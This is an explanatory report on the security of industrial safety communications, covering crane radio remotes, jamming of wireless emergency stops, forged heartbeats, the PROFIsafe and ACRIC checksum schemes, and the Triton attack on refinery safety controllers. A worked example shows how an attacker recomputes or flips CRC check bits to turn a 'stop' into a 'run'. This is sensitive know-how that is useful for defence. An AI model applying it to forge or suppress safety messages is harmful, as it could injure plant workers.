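Juuko's case shows how little pressure there was to fix such flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *Juuko DATA Packet Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2022), a record kept by Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws, shows that the team notified the US authorities in July 2018. By November the authorities had been writing to the company for months without an answer. The company then replied, but gave no details or deadline. CISA's *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control* announced new firmware in October 2020, more than two years after the report. Chemical Facility Security News (2020) noted no sign that the researchers had had a chance to check whether it worked.

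Circuit Design's answer shows that a product can meet its specification and still accept recorded commands if the specification doesn't cover attacks.

### What manufacturers sell now

Manufacturers say their products have improved since the study. In 2025 HBC-radiomatic said that it had encrypted its radio link for more than a decade and had strengthened the encryption since 2019. It plans for its next generation of products to encrypt the whole path between the processors at either end. The company also says that the study revealed no vulnerability in its systems, which is true but proves little, since none of its controllers were among the 14 devices studied. It says that it has dealt with replay, but it does not explain how its receivers recognise an old message, and encryption alone would not ensure that they do.

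Trend Micro advises owners to change pairing codes periodically, like passwords, but HBC-radiomatic sets them at the factory and forbids changes. Cranes move from site to site, and if two owners chose the same code, one operator's handset would move the other's crane. HBC-radiomatic has the better argument, because changing the code does little good if an attacker can read the new one from the next message, whereas a duplicate code can injure someone with no attacker involved. However, a fixed code serves only as an address, so the security has to come from a secret key.

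HBC-radiomatic also notes that the study left out the connection between the receiver and the machine. Commands travel over ordinary wires or an industrial network, and the standard versions of these have no protection against forgery. Someone with physical access could connect a fake receiver there, however secure the radio link is.

In June 2026 the manufacturer Cattron (2026) announced that a broad range of its remote controls and wireless emergency stops, which use encrypted communication, already met the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Some of its belt-worn controllers comply only if they were bought after 1 June 2026 with a "CRA-ready option". The act sets security requirements for products with digital components. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report serious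 incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting.

### Why old controllers stay vulnerable

The new law will not replace the controllers already on cranes. HBC-radiomatic and Cattron both put a controller's working life at 10 to 20 years, and HBC-radiomatic says spare parts and replacements for systems sold before December 2027 are exempt from the new requirements. Andersson and colleagues found a 1997 factory crane with a radio control that nobody had touched since it was installed in 2012.

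The study rated one fix, a rolling code, as "very easy" to develop but difficult to deploy. A technician has to climb to the receiver, open it and connect a cable, and the crane can't work in the meantime. The handset may also need new firmware, as Hetronic's did. Some older controllers lack the hardware for encryption, so the owner has to replace them. The manufacturer often can't warn the owner, because it sold the controller to a crane builder and never learned who bought the crane. Updates over the internet would be quicker, but they would give attackers a new route to machines they can now reach only from nearby or through a technician's computer.

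Owners also have little evidence that the repair is urgent. Campion reported in 2023 that the researchers knew of no recorded attacks. However, sabotage could easily be mistaken for a breakdown, because these controllers normally keep no logs and a site that suspects a faulty one replaces parts. An extortionist has to reveal the attack by making a demand, so the lack of known extortion cases suggests that criminals have so far found easier ways to make money.

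Insecure controllers could remain in use until the end of 2042. This rough estimate assumes that every controller sold after December 2027 is secure, that none of the earlier ones are, and that owners replace each controller after 15 years. If the ages of the existing controllers are evenly spread, half of them will still be in use in the middle of 2035. Fewer controllers are insecure than this assumes, because some manufacturers already sell secure ones, but owners who keep an insecure controller for 20 years could extend the problem beyond 2042.

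## What happens when a wireless emergency stop is jammed?

Jamming suppresses the emergency stop on a machine that waits for a stop message, but halts a machine that needs a heartbeat.

### Machines that keep going in silence

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two trash barrels on wheels that the team drove around public squares in New York by remote control over Wi-Fi. Hidden operators held down a button to move a robot and released the button to stop it. In early testing, a robot could leave Wi-Fi range just before the stop command reached it. Its motor controller then kept carrying out the last command it had received, and the operators could do nothing because no further command could get through.

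A jammer would have had the same effect on these robots, though nobody attacked them. Releasing the hold-down button stopped a robot only if the release message reached it, so the button didn't protect against lost contact. The team solved the problem with a watchdog, a timer that every incoming message resets. If one second passes without a message, the motors shut down, whatever the last command was. The watchdog had to be on the motor controller because software at the operators' end can't stop the motors when the link is dead.

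### Machines that stop in silence

The IEC standard for wireless machine controls requires every control to have an automatic stop. It must act when the system detects a fault in its safety-related parts, when the handset stops transmitting, and when no valid signal has arrived within a time the manufacturer declares. That time depends on a risk assessment of the machine but should not exceed half a second. The automatic stop must also be at least as reliable as the control's other safety stops, including any emergency stop button.

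The standard also requires that no dangerous motion start just because the signal has returned. The receiver must first get a neutral message, meaning one with no active command, and the operator must then take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. Otherwise, if a crane operator was still pressing "up" when the jamming ended, the crane would start lifting again.

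When the operator presses stop, some handsets send a stop message before they cease transmitting, while others just cease transmitting. IEC notes that sending the message can be quicker, because the receiver doesn't have to wait for the timeout. A jammer can block the message, but this delays the stop by no more than the timeout. The heartbeat acts as a permission to run that expires unless the handset renews it, and permissions for AI systems could expire in the same way.

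### How long should a machine wait?

Suppose that a handset sends one message every 50 milliseconds, that the machine stops after four missed messages in a row, and that 1% of messages fail to arrive, at random. The chance of losing four particular messages in a row is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million.

The handset sends 72,000 messages an hour, so the machine will stop without cause about once every 1,400 hours. If it runs 80 hours a week, that is one false stop every four months. A factory with 50 such machines would have one every 28 hours of operation.

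The four missed messages take up 200 milliseconds. A machine moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.4 metres in that time, before it even begins to brake. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but causes more false stops:

| Missed messages before a stop | Timeout | Travel before braking, at 2 m/s | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 ms | 0.2 m | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 150 ms | 0.3 m | 14 hours |
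| 4 | 200 ms | 0.4 m | 1,400 hours |
| 5 | 250 ms | 0.5 m | 16 years |

Waiting for one more message makes false stops a hundred times rarer but adds ten centimetres to the stopping distance. On these figures, waiting for a fifth message seems worthwhile unless people work within half a metre of the machine.

Manufacturers choose very different timeouts. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes portable control panels that send a heartbeat every 4 to 8 milliseconds, with timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds and sometimes below 10. A machine moving at 2 metres per second travels at most 6 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, but such short timeouts leave hardly any room for a lost message. B&R's *Wireless transmission of safety data* advertises that users can set openSAFETY, the company's protocol for safety messages,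 to tolerate delays of up to 2.5 seconds, so that brief interruptions don't stop the machine. At the same speed, that allows 5 metres of travel, which is acceptable only where people keep well away. B&R intends this for links between base stations and moving equipment, such as baggage carriers. IEC's half-second limit doesn't apply to these links, because its standard covers only operators' controls.

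### Bursts of interference

The figure of 1,400 hours assumes that each loss is independent of the one before, like tosses of a coin. Real interference tends to come in bursts, for instance when a forklift truck parks in front of an antenna. Suppose that the network still loses 1% of messages overall, but that after one loss the next message has a 50% chance of failing too. A burst then begins about once in every 200 messages, and one burst in eight lasts for at least four messages:

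72,000 × 0.005 × 0.5³ = 45 false stops an hour.

The average loss is unchanged, but the machine now stops every 80 seconds instead of every 1,400 hours. The average loss rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often a machine will stop.

If jamming blocks every message, the machine is certain to miss four in a row, and it stops within 200 milliseconds. A longer timeout only delays the stop, leaving the machine running for longer with nobody in control.

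A second radio link helps against ordinary interference. If two links each lose 1% of messages independently, both lose the same message only once in 10,000 times. Losing two messages in a row on both links is then as rare as losing four in a row on a single link, so the designer could halve the timeout without causing more false stops. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (Cena, Scanzio and Valenzano) found that sending everything over two Wi-Fi channels noticeably improved delivery as long as the channels' behaviour was uncorrelated. A jammer that covers both channels makes them lose messages at the same time.

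Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Athena*, used three links at once for the remote stop of a rescue robot. The parts cost less than €90. The motors lose power if none of the three links delivers anything for 300 milliseconds. The team switched the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings. The signal took 8 milliseconds on average with a clear line of sight, 33 through a stone wall, and 249 when only the slowest link was working. Two of the links share a radio band, so a single source of interference could disable both and leave only the slowest.

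### Wireless stops in the laboratory

When a worker carries a wireless stop button from one production cell to the next, the button has to disconnect from one base station and connect to another. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) measured how long this takes, sending the signal through cables and an adjustable attenuator that weakened it as distance would. On a good signal, reconnecting to a station took between 0.45 and 0.51 seconds. On a weak signal, 99% of handovers between two stations finished within 0.95 seconds, but the slowest in the tests took about 2.6 seconds.

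With a 200-millisecond timeout, the machine would therefore stop every time the worker changed cells. Beuster and colleagues suggest switching at a safe moment or fitting the button with two radios, so it can join the new station before leaving the old one. The safety layer, which includes a checksum and a message authentication code, added only about 25 milliseconds.

A stationary button does much better. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues sent a stop signal over a short-range radio link and a private 5G network to a controller and back to the machine. This took 66.8 milliseconds on average and never more than 113.5. Adding up the slowest time for every stage gave 149.6 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.3 metres in that time, so people would have to stay at least that far from moving parts. The test conditions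 were nearly ideal, with every device stationary and in plain view of an antenna about seven metres away.

For a heartbeat signal, the longest delays matter more than the average delay. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) found that Wi-Fi 6 was faster than private 5G on average, but that 5G's longest delays were more tightly bounded. Private 5G may therefore cause fewer false stops in a noisy factory.

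### Jamming a factory from outside

*Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bottling plant whose sensors, valves and controllers communicate over 5G. If sensor readings stop arriving for a set time, the controllers close the valves and stop the conveyor belt. The belt normally stands still about 55% of the time so that bottles can be filled. When a jammer outside the building was on for about half of the simulation, the belt stood still about 80% of the time, losing more than half of its normal running time.

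A jammer that aimed its signal at the plant needed roughly one three-hundredth of the power, in watts, of one that transmitted in all directions. Lenz and colleagues put it at about half, but their figures are in decibels, which are logarithmic. A weaker transmitter is easier to hide, so the threat is considerably more serious than "half" suggests.

The plant's automatic halt gave less protection against short interruptions. In another test, an attacker inside the network blocked a controller's messages five times, for longer each time. Water spilled twice, and only the longest interruption triggered the halt. An interruption shorter than the timeout can still block a critical message, such as a command to close a valve. Repeating the command in every message reduces this risk. The rescue robot's handset, for example, sends the current state of the stop button about 20 times a second.

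### The forged heartbeat

Lenz and colleagues also had the attacker replace the belt's stop commands with commands to keep moving. This caused four spills on the wired network and on 5G with good reception, and five on 5G with heavy interference. A safeguard that responds only to missing messages could not help, because messages kept arriving.

An attacker can suppress an emergency stop by blocking the handset's genuine messages and sending forged or recorded heartbeats instead. This is harder than jamming alone, because the attacker must block the genuine messages without blocking the false heartbeats. But a recorded heartbeat still has the correct checksum and address, so it meets the IEC's definition of a valid signal. Andersson and colleagues also forged heartbeats successfully on one of the crane controllers they tested.

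A message authentication code and a counter protect against forged and replayed heartbeats, but the counter has to be long enough. At 20 messages a second, a counter that runs from 0 to 31 and then restarts will repeat every 1.6 seconds, so a recorded heartbeat soon has the right number again.

Even a long counter can only confirm that messages arrive in the right order, not that they are recent. An attacker can delay every message by ten seconds without changing the codes or the order, and the machine then receives the stop command ten seconds late. To prevent this, the receiver has to check how old each message is. In openSAFETY, the receiver regularly requests the time from the sender, but this can fail on a poor radio link.

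Zafar, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary experimental evaluation of time synchronization parameters in openSAFETY*, ran the protocol over a real Wi-Fi link with added delays and 30% packet loss, partly in bursts. Time synchronization usually took less than 30 milliseconds, but with a badly chosen time limit it sometimes took more than 2.5 seconds. The receiver timed out and sent a new request while the sender was still answering the old one, so the sender ignored the new request and the receiver rejected the answers. With a limit calculated from the network's delays, the longest wait fell to about 800 milliseconds. Long waits can hold the equipment in its safe state, which delays production but does not reduce safety.

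A challenge can also prove that a heartbeat is recent. In Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, which can cut the power to a robot's motors, the robot issues a new number with every check-in, and the next check-in must contain the correct answer to it. A recording of an earlier answer normally fails. But the answer follows a published rule and requires no secret, so it proves that somebody is responding but doesn't identify them. The system has to verify identity separately, such as with a login.

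On a radio link, the space that authentication takes up in each message matters more than the time needed to compute it. In the tests for *Converging Safety and Security*, the longer messages cut the number of devices one radio channel could serve from eight to four, and to two at the fastest cycle. A factory that wants both very frequent heartbeats and strong authentication will need more radio equipment.

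### The draft revision

In November 2025 the IEC circulated a draft revision of its standard with a new clause on cybersecurity. The draft lists attacks of particular concern for wireless controls and defines levels of protection against jamming and against "record and replay". It also requires every handset to have a key switch, access code or similar lock, while the 2017 edition requires one only where the machine needs it. As with the cranes, locking the handset does not prevent an attack from a different transmitter.

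The draft does not change the definition of a valid signal, so protection against recorded heartbeats will depend only on the new clause. IEC's members finished voting in February 2026, and publication is planned for June 2027, five months after the European Union's machinery law begins to apply.

### When a stop triggers too often

People who have to keep production going may bypass a stop that interrupts them every day. They can lengthen the timeout, wire around the stop relay, or leave a switched-on handset next to the receiver. Even perfect authentication can't detect the unattended handset, because the heartbeat it sends is genuine.

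Some products let owners weaken the heartbeat or turn it off. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours), and since software version 3.3, owners can run the robot without the heartbeat service. A robot that works out of radio range may need these options, but an 18-hour timeout does not protect a person standing next to it.

An attacker could exploit this by jamming a machine now and then until the owner blames the radio and bypasses the stop. This is conjecture, not a documented attack, but it would resemble the repeated forged stops against cranes, which owners could also mistake for a fault. The owner would be less likely to blame the radio and bypass the stop if the system could report that it had been jammed.

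Recognising jamming is difficult, however. Lenz and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual message timing. It caught 19 of 20 attacks without a false alarm on the wired network, but on 5G with heavy interference it caught 15 and raised 17 false alarms. *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks* (Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues, 2026), an article from the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes analysing the radio signal itself and mentions 500 milliseconds as a possible time limit for detection in critical networks. Most machines with a heartbeat would already have stopped by then, but the operator would learn why they had stopped.

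A person whose jammer blocks an emergency stop may not be targeting the machine. Forssell and colleagues note that jammers are cheap, though illegal in most countries, and that some people use them to hide from vehicle tracking. Finland's communications authority found 714 personal satellite-navigation jammers on the roads in 2023. These target navigation signals, but some commercial models also block Wi-Fi and mobile networks.

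Under the IEC's draft, a wireless stop button must not be the only way to trigger a machine's emergency stop. A separate wired button at the machine can still stop it when somebody jams the radio or leaves the handset next to the receiver, if a worker can reach the wired button in time.

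## Why do safety networks accept forged messages?

Safety networks accept forged messages because their designers built them to detect accidental errors, and someone who knows the rules can make a forgery pass every check. Replacing radio with cable doesn't solve this, because many factories now send stop signals through the same cables as their other data.

### The black channel

Safety standards used to forbid software and networks in safety functions, so each stop button needed its own wiring to a relay. *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how one large family of factory networks came to carry safety messages. Its publisher, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, is an association of manufacturers and users that maintains PROFINET, a form of Ethernet for factories, and the older PROFIBUS. In 1999 the association published PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over its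 networks. By 2016 more than five million PROFIsafe devices were installed.

PROFIsafe treats the network as a black channel, meaning safety must not depend on it to deliver messages correctly. Cables, switches and radio links may lose, repeat, delay, reorder, misroute or corrupt messages, and they don't need safety certification. Instead, certified software in the safety controller and each safety device checks every message, and the equipment goes to its safe state if a check fails. An emergency stop can therefore share a cable with ordinary commands, and the owner can replace copper with optical fibre or Wi-Fi without a new safety assessment of the link.

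It sounds as if such a system should cope with attackers too, but its designers expect only what a fault can do.

### Checks for each kind of fault

PROFIsafe combines four checks. Both ends number the messages. A watchdog in the receiver triggers the safe state if new valid messages stop arriving. Each connection has an address that is unique on the network. Every message ends with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum that is particularly good at detecting interference. PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile*, a training page, gives examples of what could go wrong without these checks, such as an old "door closed" message that arrives after the door has opened.

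| Fault | Possible result | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated message | An old "door closed" hides an open door | Running number |
| Lost message | A request to stop disappears | Running number, timeout |
| Inserted message | A stray message releases a stopped machine | Running number, address |
| Wrong order | An earlier "run" arrives after a later "stop" | Running number |
| Delay | The stop comes too late | Timeout |
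| Misrouting | One robot receives another's permission to move | Address |
| Corruption | Interference turns "stop" into "run" | CRC |

The timeout can miss a delay that builds up gradually. In a lecture on these systems, Walter (2025), of Siemens, described a receiver that waits up to 15 milliseconds for each message. If messages leave every 10 milliseconds and each takes 1 millisecond longer to arrive than the one before, they arrive 11 milliseconds apart. The timer never runs out, but after a hundred messages the receiver is acting on information 100 milliseconds old.

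The solution is for the sender to wait for the receiver to acknowledge each message before sending the next. Each new message then leaves after the receiver has sent an acknowledgement, so if it arrives within 15 milliseconds of that acknowledgement being sent, it is at most 15 milliseconds old. This would also defeat an attacker who delays every message by ten seconds, unless the attacker can forge acknowledgements.

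Safety engineers describe some of these checks in words that suggest protection against forgery. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International lists the address under "authentication", and its *PROFIsafe the solution* warns of an ordinary message that "pretends to be a safety message". Both phrases refer to accidents, such as a faulty switch delivering a message to the wrong device, not to the proof of origin that a message authentication code gives.

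### A CRC worked by hand

To compute a CRC, a device treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the generator, and sends the remainder with the message as check bits. The arithmetic is easier than ordinary division because subtraction, written ⊕, compares two rows bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

A toy version can use the generator x³ + x + 1, which stands for the bits 1011 because it has one x³, no x², one x and one 1. Dividing by it leaves a three-bit remainder.

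Suppose that a message has four bits. The first is 0 for "stop" or 1 for "run", and the other three give a speed limit. A controller wants to send the stop message 0110. It adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, then repeatedly subtracts the generator, each time starting at the leftmost 1:

0110000 ⊕ 0101100 = 0011100

0011100 ⊕ 0010110 = 0001010

0001010 ⊕ 0001011 = 0000001

The last three bits are the remainder, so the controller sends 0110 001.

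On the way, interference flips the first bit, and 1110 001 arrives. The message now means "run". The receiver does its own division on 1110:

1110000 ⊕ 1011000 = 0101000

0101000 ⊕ 0101100 = 0000100

The receiver calculates 100, but the message came with 001, so the receiver rejects the message and the machine goes to its safe state. In messages this short, the generator catches every error of one or two bits.

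Suppose an attacker on the network changes the first bit on purpose. The attacker does the same two-line calculation and replaces 001 with 100, so 1110 100 arrives. The receiver also calculates 100, so it accepts the message and lets the machine run. The attacker needed only a public rule to turn a stop into permission to move, just as a forger of the American train-brake messages would.

### One in 2.5 billion, or every time

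Real safety protocols use longer CRCs, often of 32 bits. If interference turned a message into completely random bits, a 32-bit CRC would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. Walter warned that this need not be the worst case. With some generators, messages corrupted by moderate noise pass the check more often than completely random ones. Designers therefore have to check the CRC at every noise level and for every message length they intend to use.

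OPC UA Safety carries safety messages over OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. The OPC Foundation's *9.3.1 Probabilistic considerations (informative)* reports that, for message lengths the standard allows, the chance of a corrupted message passing the CRC never exceeds 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 2.5 billion, even if noise flips each bit with a probability of one half. The chance is several orders of magnitude higher for some lengths the standard doesn't allow.

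OPC UA Safety also makes a system practically unusable if corrupted messages arrive too often. In the strictest setting, the limit is one in ten hours, or 0.1 an hour. The expected rate of undetected errors is then at most:

0.1 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or one in about 2.9 million years.

Like the IEC's figure for wireless controls, this figure covers only noise, and a forger still succeeds every time. Lengthening the CRC to 64 bits would make undetected accidental errors billions of times rarer still, but it would not make forgery any harder. Safety standards generally base such calculations on random faults, so a very small failure rate on a certificate is not evidence of protection against forgery.

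### Numbers that never cross the network

Unlike the toy example, PROFIsafe doesn't send the running number, which it calls the Monitoring Number. Both ends generate the same series of random-looking 32-bit numbers, and each includes the current one in its CRC calculation. If the numbers differ, so will the CRCs. A forger who sees only the messages lacks this number, so it looks like a secret key.

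The number is made to look random to guard against accidental errors. Walter explained that leaving it out of the message saves space, but that unsent information can weaken the CRC when two faults coincide. For example, a faulty switch may misroute a message that interference has also damaged. If the two devices' addresses differ in an unlucky pattern, the two errors can cancel each other out in the CRC. In Walter's simulation of one such pair of addresses with a 16-bit CRC, errors got through more often than the expected one in 65,536. Random-looking numbers prevent these patterns, even if someone else can work the numbers out.

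An outsider can work out the values in each series. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, each series starts from a value derived from the connection's address. A technician may set that address with switches on the device, and the controller sends it to the device at start-up. Someone who records the start-up or copies the plant's configuration files can therefore learn the address, and the rule for generating the series is the same for every manufacturer. A proper key would be a random value known only to the two ends and never sent in readable form.

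Even a truly secret number wouldn't stop an attacker who can alter messages in transit. In the toy example, changing the first bit of the message changed the check bits from 001 to 100, flipping the first and third. Those two bits flip whenever the first message bit does, whatever the rest of the message is. Mixing a secret number into the CRC doesn't change this, because the number contributes the same amount before and after the change and cancels out. The attacker can therefore change the message and flip the matching check bits without knowing the number. Cryptographers design message authentication codes so that nobody without the key can predict how a change to the message will change the code.

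### The attacks of 2009

*Exploring Security in PROFINET IO* (Åkerberg and Björkman, 2009) showed that an attacker could take over the devices that connect a PROFINET network to sensors and motors. The attacker could control the data, and thereby the machines, without either end of the connection detecting it. This was possible both on shared networks, where every device receives all the traffic, and on switched networks, where a switch sends each message only to its intended recipient.

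That attack was on ordinary PROFINET messages. The two researchers also changed the safety data inside PROFIsafe messages, and none of the protocol's safety measures detected the change. They assumed an attacker with access to the plant's network, which usually required getting past a firewall. The attacker didn't have to steal a key, since PROFIsafe has none. *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control* (Åkerberg, 2009), a thesis that covers both attacks, states that process plants had no further protection for safety messages once someone was past the outer defences.

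These were demonstrations by researchers, and PROFIsafe has changed since. The 2016 version uses a 32-bit Monitoring Number and a 32-bit CRC, but it still contains no secret, so the weakness that allowed the attack remains.

Altering safety data is most useful to an attacker who wants to suppress a stop, because forcing one only requires blocking a few messages, for example by jamming the heartbeat.

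### Should the network provide the security?

The designers say that the network beneath the safety layer, or the defences around it, should resist attackers, because the safety layer was never meant to. OPC Foundation's *4.4 Security policy* sets no security requirements for OPC UA Safety. The owner must analyse the threats to the finished installation, and compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the layers beneath provide enough. An earlier version stated outright that the protocol contained no measures to reduce the risk of malevolent attacks. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International requires owners to keep PROFIsafe inside a "security zone", a closed part of the network that connects to the rest only through gateways with firewalls or encrypted tunnels.

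This division of labour has advantages. Safety software is slow to certify, so manufacturers want to change it as rarely as possible, but security software needs repair as soon as somebody finds a flaw. Protection beneath the safety layer also covers ordinary commands, which can do damage too.

One technical objection to putting encryption beneath a safety protocol is that it changes the pattern of errors. The usual safety calculation assumes that noise flips bits independently, but a single flipped bit in an encrypted message can turn a whole block into random bits when the receiver decrypts it. Schiller, Judd and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancement of safety communication model*, added such blocks to the model and found that engineers could keep their existing method of calculation, so the calculation is no obstacle to encryption.

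A more serious problem is that the layer beneath may have no protection at all. OPC UA has a secure channel much like the one that protects websites, so the OPC Foundation's assumption is reasonable wherever the owner uses that channel. PROFINET had nothing comparable when Åkerberg and Björkman attacked it, so its only protection was the zone around it.

A zone keeps outsiders out but does little to stop an attacker who is already inside. *Additional security measures for PROFINET's proven IT security concept* defends the use of zones but says that a successful attack on one PC within a zone bypasses the defences in front of it. It adds that zones are becoming harder to separate as networks grow and more devices offer web access.

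Alsabbagh showed that attackers with no prior knowledge of a plant or its network could manipulate the PROFINET data that controllers use as inputs and outputs. Pfrang and Meier presented two more techniques for taking over such systems in *On the Detection of Replay Attacks in Industrial Automation Networks*. Security can be handled outside the safety layer, as the designers say, but a firewall alone is a poor reason to assume that it has been.

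### Adding keys to the network

Åkerberg proposed adding security modules to PROFINET and PROFIsafe so that plants could keep both protocols. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International has since specified its own security extensions. Walz, Niemann and colleagues (2023), who helped develop these extensions, describe three classes in *PROFINET Security*.

Security Class 1 tightens network management and lets manufacturers sign the files that describe their devices, but it doesn't protect messages. In Class 2, the two ends of a connection prove their identities with digital certificates and agree on secret keys, which they use to authenticate every message. Class 3 also encrypts the real-time data. An owner who wants to keep intruders from forging safety messages therefore needs Class 2. Class 3 helps mainly if the data would reveal a trade secret, such as a recipe.

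Keys need regular replacement because the counter that protects against replay must not repeat under the same key. A 32-bit counter would run out after about 50 days if a device sent one message per millisecond. Replacing keys is awkward because a connection may have to run for years without a pause, and even a short interruption could stop the machine.

The controller and the device prepare the new key while still using the old one. The controller announces the change, and the device computes the new key and confirms that it is ready. The controller then starts sending messages with the new key, and the device follows. They coordinate the change through a spare field in their regular messages, so it adds no traffic and neither side has to meet a tight deadline.

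Compatibility is a bigger obstacle. A connection is protected only if both ends support at least Class 2, so a new controller's connection to an old device remains unprotected. Walz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no implementations were publicly available. In mid-2026 PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Cybersecurity in Industrial Communication Systems* described an ongoing field test of whether secure devices from different manufacturers work together. The organisation planned to publish the results by the end of the year. It also offered trial software that manufacturers could use to test their products, but not yet for official certification.

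Standards bodies continue to rely on closed zones, which are still the usual defence seventeen years after the attacks on PROFIsafe. IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) made OPC UA Safety an international standard. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026), joint advice from four organisations behind the main industrial protocols (FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI), includes examples of complete isolation and protection by a gateway.

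### A secret inside the CRC

For devices too old or too weak for such extensions, *ACRIC* (Lotto, Brighente and Conti, 2024) proposes turning the existing CRC field into a kind of authentication code. The two devices start the CRC calculation from a secret value instead of the standard one. They then combine the result with a one-time number derived from another shared secret. The code fits into the existing CRC field, so messages keep their length and format.

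In a test on three commercial controllers using Modbus, an old and very common industrial protocol, secured and unsecured devices worked side by side. ACRIC added about 4 microseconds per message, compared with 371 for a standard message authentication code. For a device that sends a message every millisecond, the standard code would use more than a third of the available time and ACRIC less than half a per cent.

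ACRIC stops simple replay because an old message carries the wrong one-time number. An attacker who forges a new message without the secrets has to guess the check bits, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success per guess if the field has 16 bits. Lotto and colleagues recommend suspending a device after a few failed messages to prevent repeated guessing, but an attacker could then halt communication by sending bad messages.

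An attacker can change an ACRIC message in transit, despite the claim that ACRIC prevents this. In the toy example, suppose the one-time number is 110. The controller sends the stop message 0110 with the check bits 001 ⊕ 110 = 111. An attacker who doesn't know the number flips the first bit of the message and, as before, the first and third check bits, which gives 1110 with the check bits 010. The receiver calculates 100 ⊕ 110 = 010, which matches the check bits it received, so it accepts "run".

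The secret starting value does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker needs only the difference between the CRCs of the original and altered messages, and the starting value cancels out of that difference just as the one-time number does. Lotto and colleagues considered the attack but concluded that the starting value prevents it. They had found that, with a nonzero starting value, combining the CRCs of two messages no longer gives the CRC of the combined message. That is true, but the attack does not require it. ACRIC therefore hinders an attacker who can only add messages to the network, but not one who can intercept and change them.

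A standard message authentication code, shortened to 16 bits, would fit the same field and resist such changes, though a random guess would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. It would take longer to compute and would lose the CRC's guarantee of catching certain small errors. Losing that guarantee would matter little on a black channel, because the safety layer adds its own CRC.

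## What did the Triton malware do to a plant's safety controllers?

The Triton malware gave intruders remote control of the safety controllers at a Saudi refinery and chemical plant, the computers that shut the plant down when necessary. An intruder who can rewrite a controller's software doesn't need to forge messages on the network, because the controller can then fail to act on readings that arrive intact and pass every check. In 2017 the intruders reached at least six safety controllers. They caused two shutdowns, apparently by mistake, and the second led investigators to the malware.

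### The plant and its controllers

E&E News, an American energy news service, reconstructed the incident in 2019 from unpublished documents and interviews, many with anonymous sources. It identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex of about 3,000 acres on the Red Sea coast. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical set it up as a joint venture.

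The plant used Tricon safety controllers from Schneider Electric's Triconex range. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, they monitored equipment for managing burners and recovering sulphur, where a malfunction could cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

A Tricon has three main processors, which run the same program and vote on every output. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, explains that if one processor disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against a malicious program that all three receive.

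The controller has a physical key switch and rejects new programs in the "run" position but accepts them in the "program" position. An engineer should turn the key to "program", load a change and turn it back. At Petro Rabigh, somebody had left some of the controllers in the "program" position while the plant was running.

### From the office network to the safety controllers

According to a US indictment summarised by Dark Reading, the intruders got into the company's office network in May 2017. From there they reached a historian, a server that stores the plant's past measurements. They used the historian and stolen login details to take over an engineering workstation, a computer on which engineers program plant equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which compiles public reports, dates the takeover to around 29 May.

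The workstation was part of the plant's ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety controllers. The intruders installed a backdoor on it so they could return, then studied how it communicated with the controllers.

E&E News blames the original break-in on a badly configured firewall, while the indictment doesn't explain how it happened. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that the intruders had been in the office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Investigators found plenty of other malware at the plant, so some of the older traces may have come from someone else.

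According to Dragos, many plants connect their safety and control systems because a shared network saves on wiring and support and lets operators see safety readings on their usual screens. Engineers often log in to such a network remotely from their office computers, so an intruder who steals one engineer's login can reach the safety controllers the same way.

### A shutdown with an innocent explanation

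On 2 June 2017 the intruders loaded an early version of Triton onto a controller whose key was in the "program" position. Within minutes the safety system began an emergency shutdown. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, then took it to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after seven days.

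E&E News reports that analysts consider this a missed opportunity to catch the intruders. It was easy to miss because Triton was the first publicly known malware for safety systems. Operators who count needless trips as "safe" failures, as HSE's guidance does, also have less reason to ask whether somebody caused one.

Removing the controller may have destroyed the evidence. The later version of Triton existed only in working memory, which a full reset clears. If the June version was also stored only there, it would have disappeared when the controller lost power.

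### The trip of 4 August

Over the next two months the intruders collected more passwords and updated the malware. They loaded the new version onto another controller that was set to the "program" position, and within hours it had reached several more. Dragos found that each run of the malware could affect only one controller, so the intruders probably ran it several times, either themselves or through another program. This conflicts with Dark Reading's account, which says the malware copied itself.

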